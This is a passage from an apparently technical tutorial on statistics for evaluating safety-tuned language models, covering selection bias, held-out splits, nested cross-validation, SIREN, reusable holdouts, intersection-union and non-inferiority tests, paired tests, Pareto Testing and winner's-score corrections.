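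This is a much better way to compare methods than using one chosen point for each. Every method has a curve, so none is judged only at an unfavourable setting, and all share the same model, data and training length within each benchmark. Shkabrii and colleagues also cap utility at the original model's level. On TOFU, two of the rival methods train on some of the answers to the utility test and score above the original model. The cap keeps this unfair advantage from enlarging their areas.

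However, the frontiers come from the same scores that the paper reports, and Shkabrii and colleagues describe no separate data for choosing the settings on them. At each level of forgetting, the frontier takes the best utility that any setting reached, so all the areas are probably somewhat too large. The team fixed the number of settings only on the poison benchmark. On the others, they widened each method's ranges until they covered the whole tradeoff and added values where the results changed sharply. PINT has only two hyperparameters to tune, fewer than several of its rivals, so there is no obvious reason to think it benefited most. But all runs within a benchmark used one random seed, and PINT's lead of 0.05 in average area could partly depend on that seed.

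The result on the poisoned examples is better supported. There are only 48 of them, so the detection score of a model that had forgotten them all would vary around zero with a standard error of about 0.08, and some checkpoints will seem to have forgotten more than they have. But every method had nine runs and the same checkpoint schedule, and the utility scores come from 1,000 separate texts, so this kind of luck is unlikely to produce a gap of 28 points.

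A developer who uses PINT still has to choose one setting, but the area under the frontier reflects the settings that turned out best.

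## Selecting on one dataset and reporting on another

A developer who must pick one model can choose it on a selection set and then score it on a report set that had no influence on the choice.

### Why a fresh score is unbiased

Let $c$ be the chosen candidate, $\mu_c$ its true rate and $X'_c$ its score on the report set. If the team chose $c$ without any information from the report set, then

$$E[X'_c \mid c] = \mu_c$$

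The number of candidates does not appear in this equation, so the score is unbiased whether the team searched over 16 models or 16,000. In general, a score on held-out data is valid, and supports an ordinary confidence interval, if the model is independent of those data (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*). The team therefore has to freeze the candidate, including its system prompt and sampling temperature, before scoring it.

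Testing the selected model on fresh prompts removes the selection bias, but the scores are still noisy. A model that is no better than a baseline whose scores are known exactly will still appear to beat it on both safety and capability a quarter of the time.

Each axis needs its own split. Take the earlier example of 16 candidates that all equal the baseline, with a true ASR of 14%, a true ORR of 19% and 100 prompts per axis. If the team picks the best sum of standardised gains, these are the results it should expect:

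| Prompts behind the published scores | ASR (%) | ORR (%) | Chance that the winner appears to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection prompts on both axes | 9.7 | 14.1 | 88% |
| Fresh harmful prompts, reused harmless prompts | 14.0 | 14.1 | 47% |
| Fresh prompts on both axes | 14.0 | 19.0 | 25% |

In the middle row, the safety score is accurate, but the model seems to have become almost 5 points more helpful with no loss of safety. If the second axis were MMLU, the same rule would inflate that score by only about half a point, so a team with few prompts to spare should hold out prompts for the smaller benchmark first.

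### How the separation fails

Splitting prompts at random doesn't guarantee that the selection and report sets are independent. A jailbreak benchmark may contain the same request in several wordings, and if some versions land in each set, the chosen model will repeat its lucky answers on the report set. When the copies get the same answers, the fraction of the bias that remains equals the fraction of the report set made up of copies. Selecting the best of 16 equal candidates on safety alone overstates its safety by 6.1 points, so a report set with 30% copies would still overstate it by 1.8 points. Removing exact matches leaves reworded copies in place. A more reliable method is to group prompts by underlying request and attack template, then assign each group to one set.

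Revising the judge can also break the separation between the selection and report sets. Suppose a team reads its own model's apparent failures on the report set, finds that the judge has mislabelled some refusals, and rewrites the judge's instructions. Rescoring every model with the new instructions doesn't restore a fair comparison, because the team fitted them to how its own model refuses. The team should use answers to the selection prompts, including the baseline's, to settle on a judge.

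Even a judge that nobody has adjusted can give misleading scores. If it scores vague but harmful answers as refusals, the search will favour models that give vague answers, and those models will score well again on new prompts graded by the same judge. A different judge or human graders could reveal the error.

A team may also resume its search after a disappointing result on the report set. If it tests four independent candidates on that set, all equal to the baseline, and stops when one appears to dominate, its chance of a false winner rises from 25% with one candidate to as much as 68%. Publishing the better of two such scores makes an ASR on 100 prompts look about 2 points better than it is. *The Safety Operator* used a three-way split but then picked its "strongest" candidates by their test scores. Once a team has chosen this way, the report set is part of the selection data, and only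 new prompts can give an unbiased score.

### What splitting costs

Many safety benchmarks have only a few hundred prompts, and each prompt reserved for reporting leaves one fewer for choosing a good model. The table shows the effect for a benchmark of 300 harmful prompts. It assumes independent, normally distributed errors and 16 candidates whose true attack success rates have a mean of 14% and a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points.

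| Selection prompts | Report prompts | True improvement of the chosen model (points) | Standard error of the reported ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 200 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 150 | 150 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 100 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

If the team used all 300 prompts both to choose a model and to report its score, the chosen model would be 5.4 points better than average but would look 7.1 points better. Splitting the prompts evenly removes this exaggeration, but it lowers the chosen model's real safety by 0.6 points and raises the standard error from 2.0 to 2.8 points. The split is usually worthwhile, although a standard error of 2.8 points is too large to confirm a gain of 2 or 3 points.

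A team can also write more prompts, as *The Safety Operator* did with a language model. The team then has to rescore the baseline on the new prompts, because they may be easier or harder than the old ones.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation lets every prompt serve both purposes, but never for the same decision. With 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, it works as follows:

1. Divide the prompts into five folds, each with 60 harmful and 60 harmless prompts, and keep near-duplicates together.
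2. Set one fold aside. Score every candidate on the other four and choose one by a written rule.
3. Score that candidate on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each fold has been the one set aside. The winner may differ from fold to fold.
5. Average the five scores on each axis.
6. Apply the rule to all the prompts to choose the model for release. Publish the averages from step 5 as the estimate of its performance.

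The averages estimate the performance of the selection rule, not of any one model. They tend to be slightly pessimistic because each choice in step 2 used only 80% of the prompts.

The method is "nested" because step 2 can contain its own cross-validation. If the candidates learn from the same data, the team has to train each hyperparameter setting on some of the four folds and score it on the rest. Repeating this inner cross-validation also helps. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found much less overfitting with five-fold cross-validation repeated five times than with a single holdout, in runs that drew new splits for each setting.

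Nested cross-validation needs no retraining when the candidates are existing checkpoints, merges or steered models. The team has already scored every candidate on every prompt, so it can repeat the selection in each fold by looking up the scores. But this removes the bias only from the steps that the team repeats. If it used scores from all the prompts to decide which merges to try next, every fold has already influenced the list of candidates, and repeating only the final selection doesn't remove that bias.

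Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue on statistical grounds for repeating the whole selection procedure inside every split, because the chosen hyperparameters reflect noise in the data used to choose them. This remains true even if the team later retrains the model on a different part of the same dataset.

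Their second set of experiments measured the effect on 13 datasets with a classifier that has only two hyperparameters. In one protocol, they tuned once on all the data and then ran ten-fold cross-validation with the settings fixed. In the other, they tuned again inside each fold. These are some of the error rates, with the gap between the best and worst of three rival classifiers from a separate, unbiased comparison:

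| Dataset | Tuned once (%) | Tuned in each fold (%) | Bias (points) | Gap between classifiers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 26.28 | 27.47 | 1.19 | 0.22 |
| Thyroid | 3.74 | 4.28 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Titanic | 22.17 | 22.49 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Banana | 10.36 | 10.50 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Twonorm | 2.48 | 2.50 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

Tuning once gave a lower error on all 13 datasets, and the difference was more than twice its standard error on 11. On seven, the bias was larger than the entire gap between the three classifiers. A paper that used the biased protocol for its own method and the unbiased one for its rivals could therefore report a win on most of these datasets even if the methods performed equally well.

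Cawley and Talbot also found a bias that does not depend on reusing test data. Many studies had tuned on the first five of 100 random partitions of a dataset and used the median settings for all 100. On a heart disease dataset, this lowered one classifier's error from 16.7% to 15.7%. When Cawley and Talbot repeated the comparison on artificial data, with no overlap between the sets, the median settings still gave lower errors. The median of five searches varies less than the result of one, so the protocol evaluates a better-tuned method than a user with one dataset would have. For the same reason, a paper that claims a method works with 100 validation prompts should not tune it on 500.

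### SIREN

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN for searches that are expensive to repeat, such as automated searches for a better prompt. The search uses its own data and ends with a frozen shortlist of candidates. The researchers then take a separate pool of questions and split it at random, usually in half. They score every candidate on one half and convert the scores into weights:

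$$q_k = \frac{e^{S_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_j/\tau}}$$

Here $S_k$ is candidate $k$'s score, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and a smaller $\tau$ gives more weight to the best candidates. The researchers use the other half of the pool to compute new scores, then average these using the weights. They repeat this with several random splits (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.

SIREN computes the confidence interval with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new set of questions. Each question can affect the estimate directly, through the held-out scores, and indirectly, by changing the weights. SIREN adds up both effects for each question, then multiplies each question's total by a random number. It repeats the multiplication 2,000 times with new random numbers to measure how much the estimate varies, without rerunning the search.

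The result estimates how well a selection rule performs on a fixed shortlist. The rule picks one candidate at random, using the weights as probabilities, so the estimate is not the score of any particular model. It also doesn't account for the different shortlist the team might get if it ran the search again.

The guarantee is approximate and improves as the pool grows. It assumes that the questions are independent draws, that the search never used them, and that the number of candidates and splits stays fixed. The weights also have to change smoothly with the scores. Always picking the top scorer breaks this condition, because a tiny change in a score can switch the winner. In simulations with 500 questions and two candidates of similar quality, the 95% intervals for that rule contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time. With smooth weights, they did so at least 93.7% of the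 time.

Another simulation shows the problem SIREN is meant to prevent. Two systems had identical candidates and were tested on the same 500 questions. The first system won 48% of the time when each reported its best of three candidates, but 94% of the time when it reported its best of 50 against the other's best of three. SIREN's estimates for the first system were within 0.4 points of the truth on average, regardless of how many candidates that system had.

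### Eleven models on MMLU-Pro

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions in MMLU-Pro. On each subject, they tuned prompts for 11 open models using two search methods, random search and DSPy, with four budgets each, which made 176 combinations. The search used 100 questions per subject, and the separate pools had 1,251 for mathematics and 1,101 for law. The table shows how far, on average, the shortlist's highest score and SIREN's estimate each were from the performance of SIREN's rule. It also shows how often each led to the correct conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

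| Subject and search | Highest score: error (points) | SIREN: error (points) | Highest score: right answers | SIREN: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

Most of the difference in these results may come from SIREN's selection rule rather than from selection bias. With $\tau$ set to 1, as in the experiments, a candidate that is 10 percentage points more accurate than another gets only about 10% more weight, so the rule comes close to picking from the shortlist at random. The highest score on the shortlist would be above the average even if luck played no part.

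This can change a conclusion, as it did for the model Yi-1.5. In one mathematics search with DSPy, the model's default prompt scored 19.6%. The highest score on the shortlist was 21.4%, which suggests that tuning helped. SIREN's estimate was 19.3%, which suggests that tuning did slight harm. But when Zhang and colleagues repeatedly chose the best candidate on one part of the pool and scored it on the other, the average was 21.1%, so about 1.5 points of the 1.8-point gain remained on held-out questions. In this case, SIREN's estimate would mislead a developer who plans to deploy the best prompt.

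The paper acknowledges that the comparison mixes two effects, and an appendix evaluates each method against its own rule. There, the highest score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24, and both gave the right answer in 165 of 176 cases. This check treats the observed scores as the candidates' true scores, so it cannot detect whether luck raised the highest one. The 0.22 is probably too low, but the bias should still be modest with more than 1,000 questions and at most ten candidates.

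A single split is less reliable on a small benchmark. Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on 164 programming tasks, 64 of them reserved for reporting, under two search budgets. With the smaller budget, a single split into selection and scoring parts had an average error of 0.1 points, but its typical error in either direction was 4.3 points. The highest score was typically off by 2.6 points, the average over repeated splits by 1.9 and SIREN by 1.4. These errors are again measured against SIREN's own rule, which favours SIREN. Still, an unbiased score from a few dozen items can be further from the truth than a biased score from all the items, which is a good reason to average over many splits.

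SIREN handles one score, and a version for safety and helpfulness would need several changes:

- **Weights.** They would have to depend on both ASR and ORR, and the same weights would have to apply to both axes, because a single model produces both rates.
- **Capability floors.** A strict cut-off is not smooth, so candidates near the floor would have to lose weight gradually.
- **Splits and intervals.** Harmful and harmless prompts would need separate splits but a joint bootstrap, because a harmful prompt can change the weights and so affect the estimated ORR.
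- **Baseline.** It would have to answer the same prompts, so that the bootstrap could produce a joint confidence region for the two differences.

Averaging over candidates is also riskier with two axes. Averaging the invented models A and D with equal weights gives an ASR of 25% and an ORR of 17.5%, a combination that neither model has and that model B dominates. A small $\tau$ would reduce the problem but bring the rule closer to always picking the winner, where the guarantee fails.

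### When a whole field shares one test set

A team can follow all of these rules and still benefit from other people's choices. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that researchers build on published methods whose inventors presumably tried many models on the same public test set and reported only the best. A new method may therefore inherit settings that happen to suit that test set.

In theory, this kind of reuse can lead to much larger errors than a large search. According to the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the largest error among $k$ models fixed in advance and tested on $n$ items grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. If researchers design each model after seeing earlier scores, the largest error can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$.

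*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a competitor with no skill at a task can still get a high score. The competitor submits many sets of random answers to the same yes-or-no questions, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 questions, the best single submission would score about 52.6%, but the majority vote would score about 61%, by a rough calculation. On new questions, the vote would score 50%.

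The reusable holdout, introduced by Dwork and colleagues in 2015, limits how much a test set reveals. It compares a model's average score on the training data with its score on the hidden holdout. If the two differ by less than a small, randomly varied threshold, the researcher sees only the training score. Otherwise, the researcher sees the holdout score with random noise added. Each of these noisy answers uses up part of a fixed budget. The number of questions the method can validly answer can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

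This guarantee is of little use for a small safety benchmark. With the constants in the main theorem, guaranteeing 16 answers to within 10 points with 95% confidence would take about 1.1 million prompts, even with a budget of one. The method may work much better than the theorem guarantees, but someone has to keep the holdout secret, and most safety benchmarks are public.

The Ladder is a simpler method, in which a leaderboard shows a competitor a new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Competitors therefore learn almost nothing from small lucky gains. Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to replay 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. The rankings barely changed, but the contest had little overfitting to correct. The leading submissions did slightly worse on the public data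 than on the hidden data, by an amount within normal variation.

Later studies reached similar conclusions. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final rankings in Kaggle competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* describes a project that built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 using the original procedures. Most scores fell, but newer models kept their lead over older ones, which would be unlikely if that lead had come from overfitting.

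Several explanations are plausible, and more than one may be right. Models make similar mistakes, so differences between their scores depend less on chance. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who check only whether a new model clearly beats the last one are, in effect, using the Ladder. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that a test set is harder to overfit when each item has many possible labels.

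Safety evaluation has less of this protection. Safety benchmarks are far smaller than ImageNet, and a judge usually sorts answers into two classes, refusal and compliance, compared with ImageNet's 1,000. Competing methods are also often only a few points apart on a safety–capability plot, so an error too small to change the ranking of a decade of image classifiers could still change which method appears to win.

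## Statistical tests and corrected estimates for improvement on both axes

Even on fresh prompts, a candidate that is only as good as its baseline can look better on both axes by chance. A statistical test limits how often a team mistakes noise for improvement. The team states a null hypothesis, the possibility it wants to rule out, and calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable if the null hypothesis is true. If the team claims success only when the p-value is at most α, usually 5%, then the probability of a false claim when the null hypothesis is true is at most α.

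### Passing on both axes

For a claim of improvement on both axes, the null hypothesis is that the candidate is no better than the baseline on at least one of them. With $\Delta_S$ and $\Delta_H$ as the true gains in safety and helpfulness,

$$H_0:\ \Delta_S \le 0 \ \text{ or } \ \Delta_H \le 0$$

The standard procedure is the intersection–union test. The team runs a one-sided test on each axis at level α and claims success only if both pass. The test gets its name because the null hypothesis is a union (no gain in safety or no gain in capability) and the claim is an intersection (gains in both).

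Because the candidate has to pass the tests on both axes, the team doesn't need the stricter threshold usually used to offset the extra chance of error from a second test. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, prove an equivalent result for the larger of the two p-values. If the null hypothesis is true, at least one axis has no real gain. The larger p-value can't fall to α unless that axis's own p-value does, which happens with probability at most α. The proof holds however the errors on the two axes are related.

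The actual error rate depends on the other axis. This table shows the chance of a false claim when the candidate's true helpfulness equals the baseline's, α is 5% and the errors on the two axes are independent:

| True gain in safety (standard errors) | Chance of a false claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 3.2% |
| 3 | 4.6% |
| Very large | 5% |

If a candidate has no gain on either axis, the chance that it passes both tests by luck is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. If it is much safer but no more helpful, it is almost certain to pass the safety test, and the chance of a false claim rises to its maximum of about 5%. Safety training often produces models like this, so a team can't relax the thresholds on the grounds that two lucky results are unlikely.

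The test needs a lot of data. A truly better candidate needs about an 89% chance of passing each of two independent tests to have an 80% chance of passing both. If the true attack success rate falls from 14% to 10%, an 89% chance of passing the safety test requires about 1,100 harmful prompts per model when the two models answer different prompts.

The same logic applies to several baselines. To claim that a method beats all four baselines on both axes, a team must pass eight tests, each at the 5% level, and needs no correction for multiple testing. A team that looks through the four comparisons and reports whichever one passes does need a correction, because it selected the result after seeing the tests.

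### Correcting for the search

Suppose a team tests 20 independent candidates at 5%, all much safer than the baseline and exactly as helpful. The chance of at least one false claim is

$$1 - (1-0.05)^{20} = 64\%$$

If the 20 candidates equalled the baseline on both axes, the chance of at least one false positive would be only about 5%. The 64% figure is the worst case for independent tests, and the chance will usually be lower when candidates share prompts and a baseline.

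The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level α by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, a candidate must pass the test on each axis at 0.25% instead of 5%, so it must lead by 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.64. This keeps the chance of any false claim at or below 5% even if the candidates' errors are correlated, although the correction is then stricter than necessary.

The Holm correction is a refinement that can confirm more candidates with the same guarantee. The team sorts the $K$ combined p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with $\alpha/K$, the next with $\alpha/(K-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first failure. Here is an invented example with four candidates:

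| Candidate | Safety p-value | Helpfulness p-value | Combined p-value | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni compares every combined p-value with 0.0125 and confirms only the first candidate, while Holm confirms three. But Holm doesn't help a team that wants to publish just one model, because its first step is the same as Bonferroni's.

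A team that freezes a single candidate and tests it on fresh data needs neither correction. It can run one intersection–union test at 5%, however many models it rejected before choosing that candidate. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) derives general adjustments for p-values that researchers use only after some selection. When the selection used separate, independent data, the adjustment leaves the p-value unchanged.

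This simplicity sacrifices some statistical power, the chance of detecting a real improvement. Goeman and Solari (2022) argue in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* that for every method that selects hypotheses and then tests them on the remaining information, there is a method that tests the full list from the start and is at least as powerful. The proof is almost trivial because a select-then-test method is already one way of testing the full list. The result therefore doesn't show that Bonferroni in particular is more powerful than splitting the data.

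Testing every candidate on all the prompts with a Bonferroni correction can detect a real improvement more often than selecting on half the prompts and testing on the other half. Suppose that one of 20 candidates is better than the baseline on a single metric, by four standard errors on the full benchmark, and that the other 19 equal the baseline, whose rate is known exactly. The Bonferroni test confirms the better candidate 88% of the time. If the team instead picks the top scorer on half the prompts and tests only that one on the other half, it confirms the better candidate about 71% of the time.

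Splitting the prompts into one set for choosing the winner and another for testing it has two practical advantages over a Bonferroni correction. Bonferroni requires a complete count of everything the team scored, including abandoned settings, and it assumes that the team didn't design later candidates in response to earlier scores on the same prompts. It also leaves the winner's published score inflated, even when the claim of improvement is sound.

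Data carving tests the winning method on the selection data and fresh data together, adjusting for how the winner was selected. Sood tried a version of this on 92 psychology studies and their replications and found 47 significant effects, compared with 34 from the replications alone. The adjustment requires an exact description of the selection rule, which a team can't give if it chose the winner by comparing scatter plots by eye.

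### Safer at no cost

A claim that a method improves safety at no cost to capability is different from a claim of improvement on both axes. It requires superiority on safety and non-inferiority on capability. Non-inferiority means that any loss is smaller than a margin $m$, fixed in advance. No finite benchmark can prove that a loss is exactly zero, so the claim has no testable meaning without a margin. If $L$ is the true loss of capability, the null hypothesis becomes

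$$H_0:\ \Delta_S \le 0 \ \text{ or } \ L \ge m$$

The intersection–union test applies as before. For the capability half, the team calculates a one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss, which is roughly the measured loss plus 1.64 standard errors. This half passes if the bound is below $m$.

Many papers instead report that capability did not fall significantly. This reverses the burden of proof, because the null hypothesis becomes that there was no loss, and a small benchmark rarely provides enough data to reject it. Suppose the over-refusal rate rises from 19% to 25%, with each model tested on a different set of 100 harmless prompts. The standard error of the difference is 5.8 points, so the rise is not significant. But the 95% interval runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 17, so the data are compatible with a model that refuses almost twice as many harmless requests. With fewer prompts,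 the same rise would be even less significant, so a weaker evaluation makes it easier to report no significant loss.

Even a measured gain can fail a non-inferiority test. In *The Safety Operator*, the interval for the best readable instruction included a 7.9-point rise in over-refusal, so the result could not support a claim of "no cost" with a 2-point margin.

The margin should be the largest loss that users of the model would accept, and the team has to set it before seeing the scores. The team should also measure the loss from the original model. If it compares each method with the previous one instead, five successive methods can each lose just under a point and pass with a one-point margin, while the last model is almost five points worse than the original.

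A capability floor, such as the 95% rule in unlearning research, is weaker than a non-inferiority test because it checks only the measured score. A candidate whose true score is exactly at the floor passes half the time, but it would pass a non-inferiority test with the same threshold at most 5% of the time.

An average can also hide a loss in one area. To prevent this, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, limit the loss of accuracy separately for each class of input. A safety team could do the same for each capability benchmark. If every benchmark had to pass, the team would not need to correct for the number of benchmarks, but it would need more data.

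### Paired tests on shared prompts

The calculations above assume that the candidate and the baseline answered different prompts. When they answer the same ones, a paired test is usually more precise. It uses only the prompts on which the two models differ, because those on which they agree provide no evidence about which is better.

Suppose the baseline complies with 28 of 200 harmful prompts and the candidate with 18, so the attack success rate falls from 14% to 9%. Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which only the baseline complied and $c$ the number on which only the candidate did. If the models were equally safe, each of these $b + c$ prompts would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. This is McNemar's test, and the standard error of the difference is

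$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b = 12$ and $c = 2$, the one-sided p-value is the chance of at least 12 heads in 14 fair coin tosses, which is 0.006. An unpaired test on the same rates gives 0.06. But if $b$ were 25 and $c$ were 15, the rates would be unchanged and the paired p-value would be about 0.08. Pairing helps when the models mostly agree, as two versions of one base model usually do. Readers cannot tell which case applies if a paper publishes only the two rates.

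Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed for a non-inferiority test. If both models have a true over-refusal rate of 19% and the margin is 2 percentage points, an unpaired test needs about 4,800 harmless prompts per model for an 80% chance of passing. If the models disagree on only 5% of prompts, a paired test needs about 770.

When a team samples several answers to each prompt, it should average each model's scores on that prompt, take the difference between the models' averages, and calculate the standard error from these per-prompt differences, because five answers to each of 100 prompts are not 500 independent observations. Rewordings of the same request should be grouped for the same reason.

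Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues use a paired loss to measure how much worse a language model performs when they skip some of its computation. For each example, the loss is 1 if only the full model is right, −1 if only the reduced model is right, and 0 otherwise. They then replace −1 with 0 because their p-values require losses between 0 and 1. This makes the test stricter, but it matters little in their setting because they expect the reduced model to correct the full one only rarely. Safety training, however, could change many answers in both directions. If it made 6% of answers wrong and corrected another 5%, the net loss would be one point, but the loss under this rule would be six. Rescaling the original loss to run from 0 to 1 would avoid this.

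### Pareto Testing

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues designed Pareto Testing for searches with many configurations and several requirements. Suppose a developer wants an attack success rate of at most 15%, an over-refusal rate of at most 20% and, within those limits, the highest capability. The method works as follows:

1. Fix the limits and an error tolerance δ, such as 5%.
2. Divide the data at random into two parts.
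3. Score every configuration on the first part and keep those on the measured frontier for all three metrics.
4. For each one, use the first part to calculate a p-value for the null hypothesis that it breaks at least one limit. This is the larger of the p-values for the two limits. Sort the configurations from smallest to largest.
5. Recalculate the p-values on the second part, in that order. Certify each configuration whose p-value is at most δ, and stop at the first failure.
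6. Choose the most capable of the certified configurations. If there are none, report none.

Every test in step 5 uses the full δ, however many configurations the frontier contains. Because testing stops at the first failure, the developer can't certify any unsafe configuration without certifying the first one in the order that truly breaks a limit. The chance of certifying that one is at most δ, so the chance of certifying any unsafe configuration is also at most δ. This argument depends on fixing the order with separate data. The drawback is that one unlucky failure early in the order prevents the developer from certifying any later configuration.

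Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues evaluated Pareto Testing on five text classification tasks with BERT, a language model from 2018. They tried 6,480 ways of skipping parts of the model's computation, aiming to minimise computation while limiting the loss of accuracy. They allowed a 10% chance of exceeding that limit, for which a Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value below 0.00002. On every task and at every limit they tried, Pareto Testing found configurations that needed less computation than those found by the other methods with a guarantee. On one task, they also tested two methods that didn't correct for the search. One chose the configuration that needed the least computation among those that met the limit on the calibration data, and the other did the same among those with a low enough p-value. Both exceeded the limit on new data more than 10% of the time.

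Farzaneh and Simeone's 2026 tutorial places Pareto Testing within a larger family of methods. One extension uses prior knowledge about which settings should be more reliable, which helps when there is too little data to order them well. Others let a team check results as they arrive and stop early without invalidating the guarantee. Still others combine many automatic labels with a few trusted ones, which could suit safety evaluation because human grading is expensive and judge models make mistakes.

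The tutorial also shows that a search controlling only one requirement can pick a setting that violates another. In a simulated wireless network, Farzaneh and Simeone set limits on the delays of two groups of users and repeated the selection on 100 random splits. When they tested only the first group's limit, the chosen setting broke the second group's limit in 83% of runs, and when they tested only the second, it broke the first in 87%. Pareto Testing controlled both risks.

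These guarantees still require enough data. If a candidate complies with 10 of 100 harmful prompts and the limit is 15%, the exact binomial p-value is 0.10. To pass at the 5% significance level, it could comply with at most eight prompts. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that the tutorial uses as its basic example, gives a p-value of 0.61 for the same result. The tutorial recommends more refined p-values, such as the exact one, to improve power.

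### Meeting limits and beating a baseline

A paper that claims a model dominates a baseline has to test the difference between them on each axis. Certifying that the model meets fixed limits isn't enough, because the baseline may meet them too. For example, a baseline with true rates of 14% and 19% would meet limits of 15% and 20%, and it might be better than the certified model on both axes. Meeting the limits may be enough for a developer with a release standard.

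The baseline's measured score is noisy too, so using it as a fixed limit produces too many false positives. If the candidate and baseline are equally good and their errors are independent and equally large, a test that treats the baseline's score as exact will pass 12% of the time on one axis instead of 5%. The correct approach is to define each risk as the paired difference between the candidate and the baseline, with a limit of zero for superiority or $m$ for non-inferiority. Pareto Testing can then certify improvements with the same procedure, provided the p-values are valid for differences, which can be negative.

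### Correcting the winner's score

When no fresh data exist, or a reader has only a table of scores from a finished search, several methods can estimate the winner's true performance from the same data used to select it.

Shrinkage pulls every score towards the average of all the candidates. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, give a version that estimates the amount of shrinkage from the data:

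$$\hat v_k = w_k X_k + (1-w_k)\bar X, \qquad w_k = \frac{\hat\sigma_\mu^2}{\hat\sigma_\mu^2 + SE_k^2}$$

Here $X_k$ is candidate $k$'s score, $\bar X$ is the average score and $\hat\sigma_\mu^2$ is the estimated variance of the true values. Suppose 16 candidates have measured attack success rates that average 14% with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and each score has a standard error of 3.5 points. Subtracting the noise variance from the total variance gives $\hat\sigma_\mu^2$ = 4.5² − 3.5² = 8, so the weight is 8/20.25, or about 0.4. A winner that scored 6% gets a corrected estimate of 10.8%. If the scores had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, noise would explain all of the variation and the corrected estimate would be 14%.

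With few candidates, the estimate $\hat\sigma_\mu^2$ is noisy. Shrinkage can also lower the score of a candidate too much when it really is far better than the rest. In a sweep from cautious to permissive settings, the grand average is a poor target because the settings differ by design. It would make more sense to shrink each score towards a smooth curve through the sweep.

McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, start from the best score that luck alone should produce. If no candidate is truly better than the baseline, the expected lead of the best of $K$ is approximately

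$$\hat\sigma_K\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{K-0.5}{K}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations and $\hat\sigma_K$ is an estimate of the spread, which they fit to the better half of the scores. A winner with a smaller lead than this is practically indistinguishable from the rest. In the example above, with the baseline also at 14% and a fitted spread of 4.5 points, the threshold is 1.86 × 4.5 = 8.4 points. The winner's 8-point lead falls just short.

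The shrinkage estimate of this winner's gain is about 3 points, while the order-statistic rule gives no clear evidence of a gain. The results differ because the rule counts all the variation between candidates as noise, and shrinkage first subtracts the variation that the standard errors can explain. If the standard errors are reliable, shrinkage uses more information.

McLatchie and Vehtari also turn the threshold into a correction for statistical models that grow by one variable at a time. They subtract 1.5 times the threshold from gains below it and leave larger gains unchanged. The 1.5 comes from a property of Bayesian cross-validation they took from a single example, so there is no reason to apply it to safety benchmarks. The jump at the threshold is hard to justify, since a lead slightly above it will usually be inflated too. Their method assumes independent, normally distributed scores.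 They provide a check for extreme values that works with ten or more candidates, and recommend nested cross-validation or a bootstrap when it fails.

No correction is best for every purpose. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 observations. When the options were similar, the least biased estimate of the winner's value came from selecting on half the data, scoring on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging. When the options differed greatly, the uncorrected score did best. The uncorrected scores were also always the best guide for choosing which option to use, rather than estimating its value.

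### Intervals for the winner

A corrected estimate still needs a confidence interval. The simplest choice is a simultaneous interval, which is wide enough to hold for all the candidates at once and therefore for whichever one wins. With 16 independent candidates, a one-sided 95% bound lies 2.73 standard errors from the winner's score, instead of the 1.64 for a single candidate.

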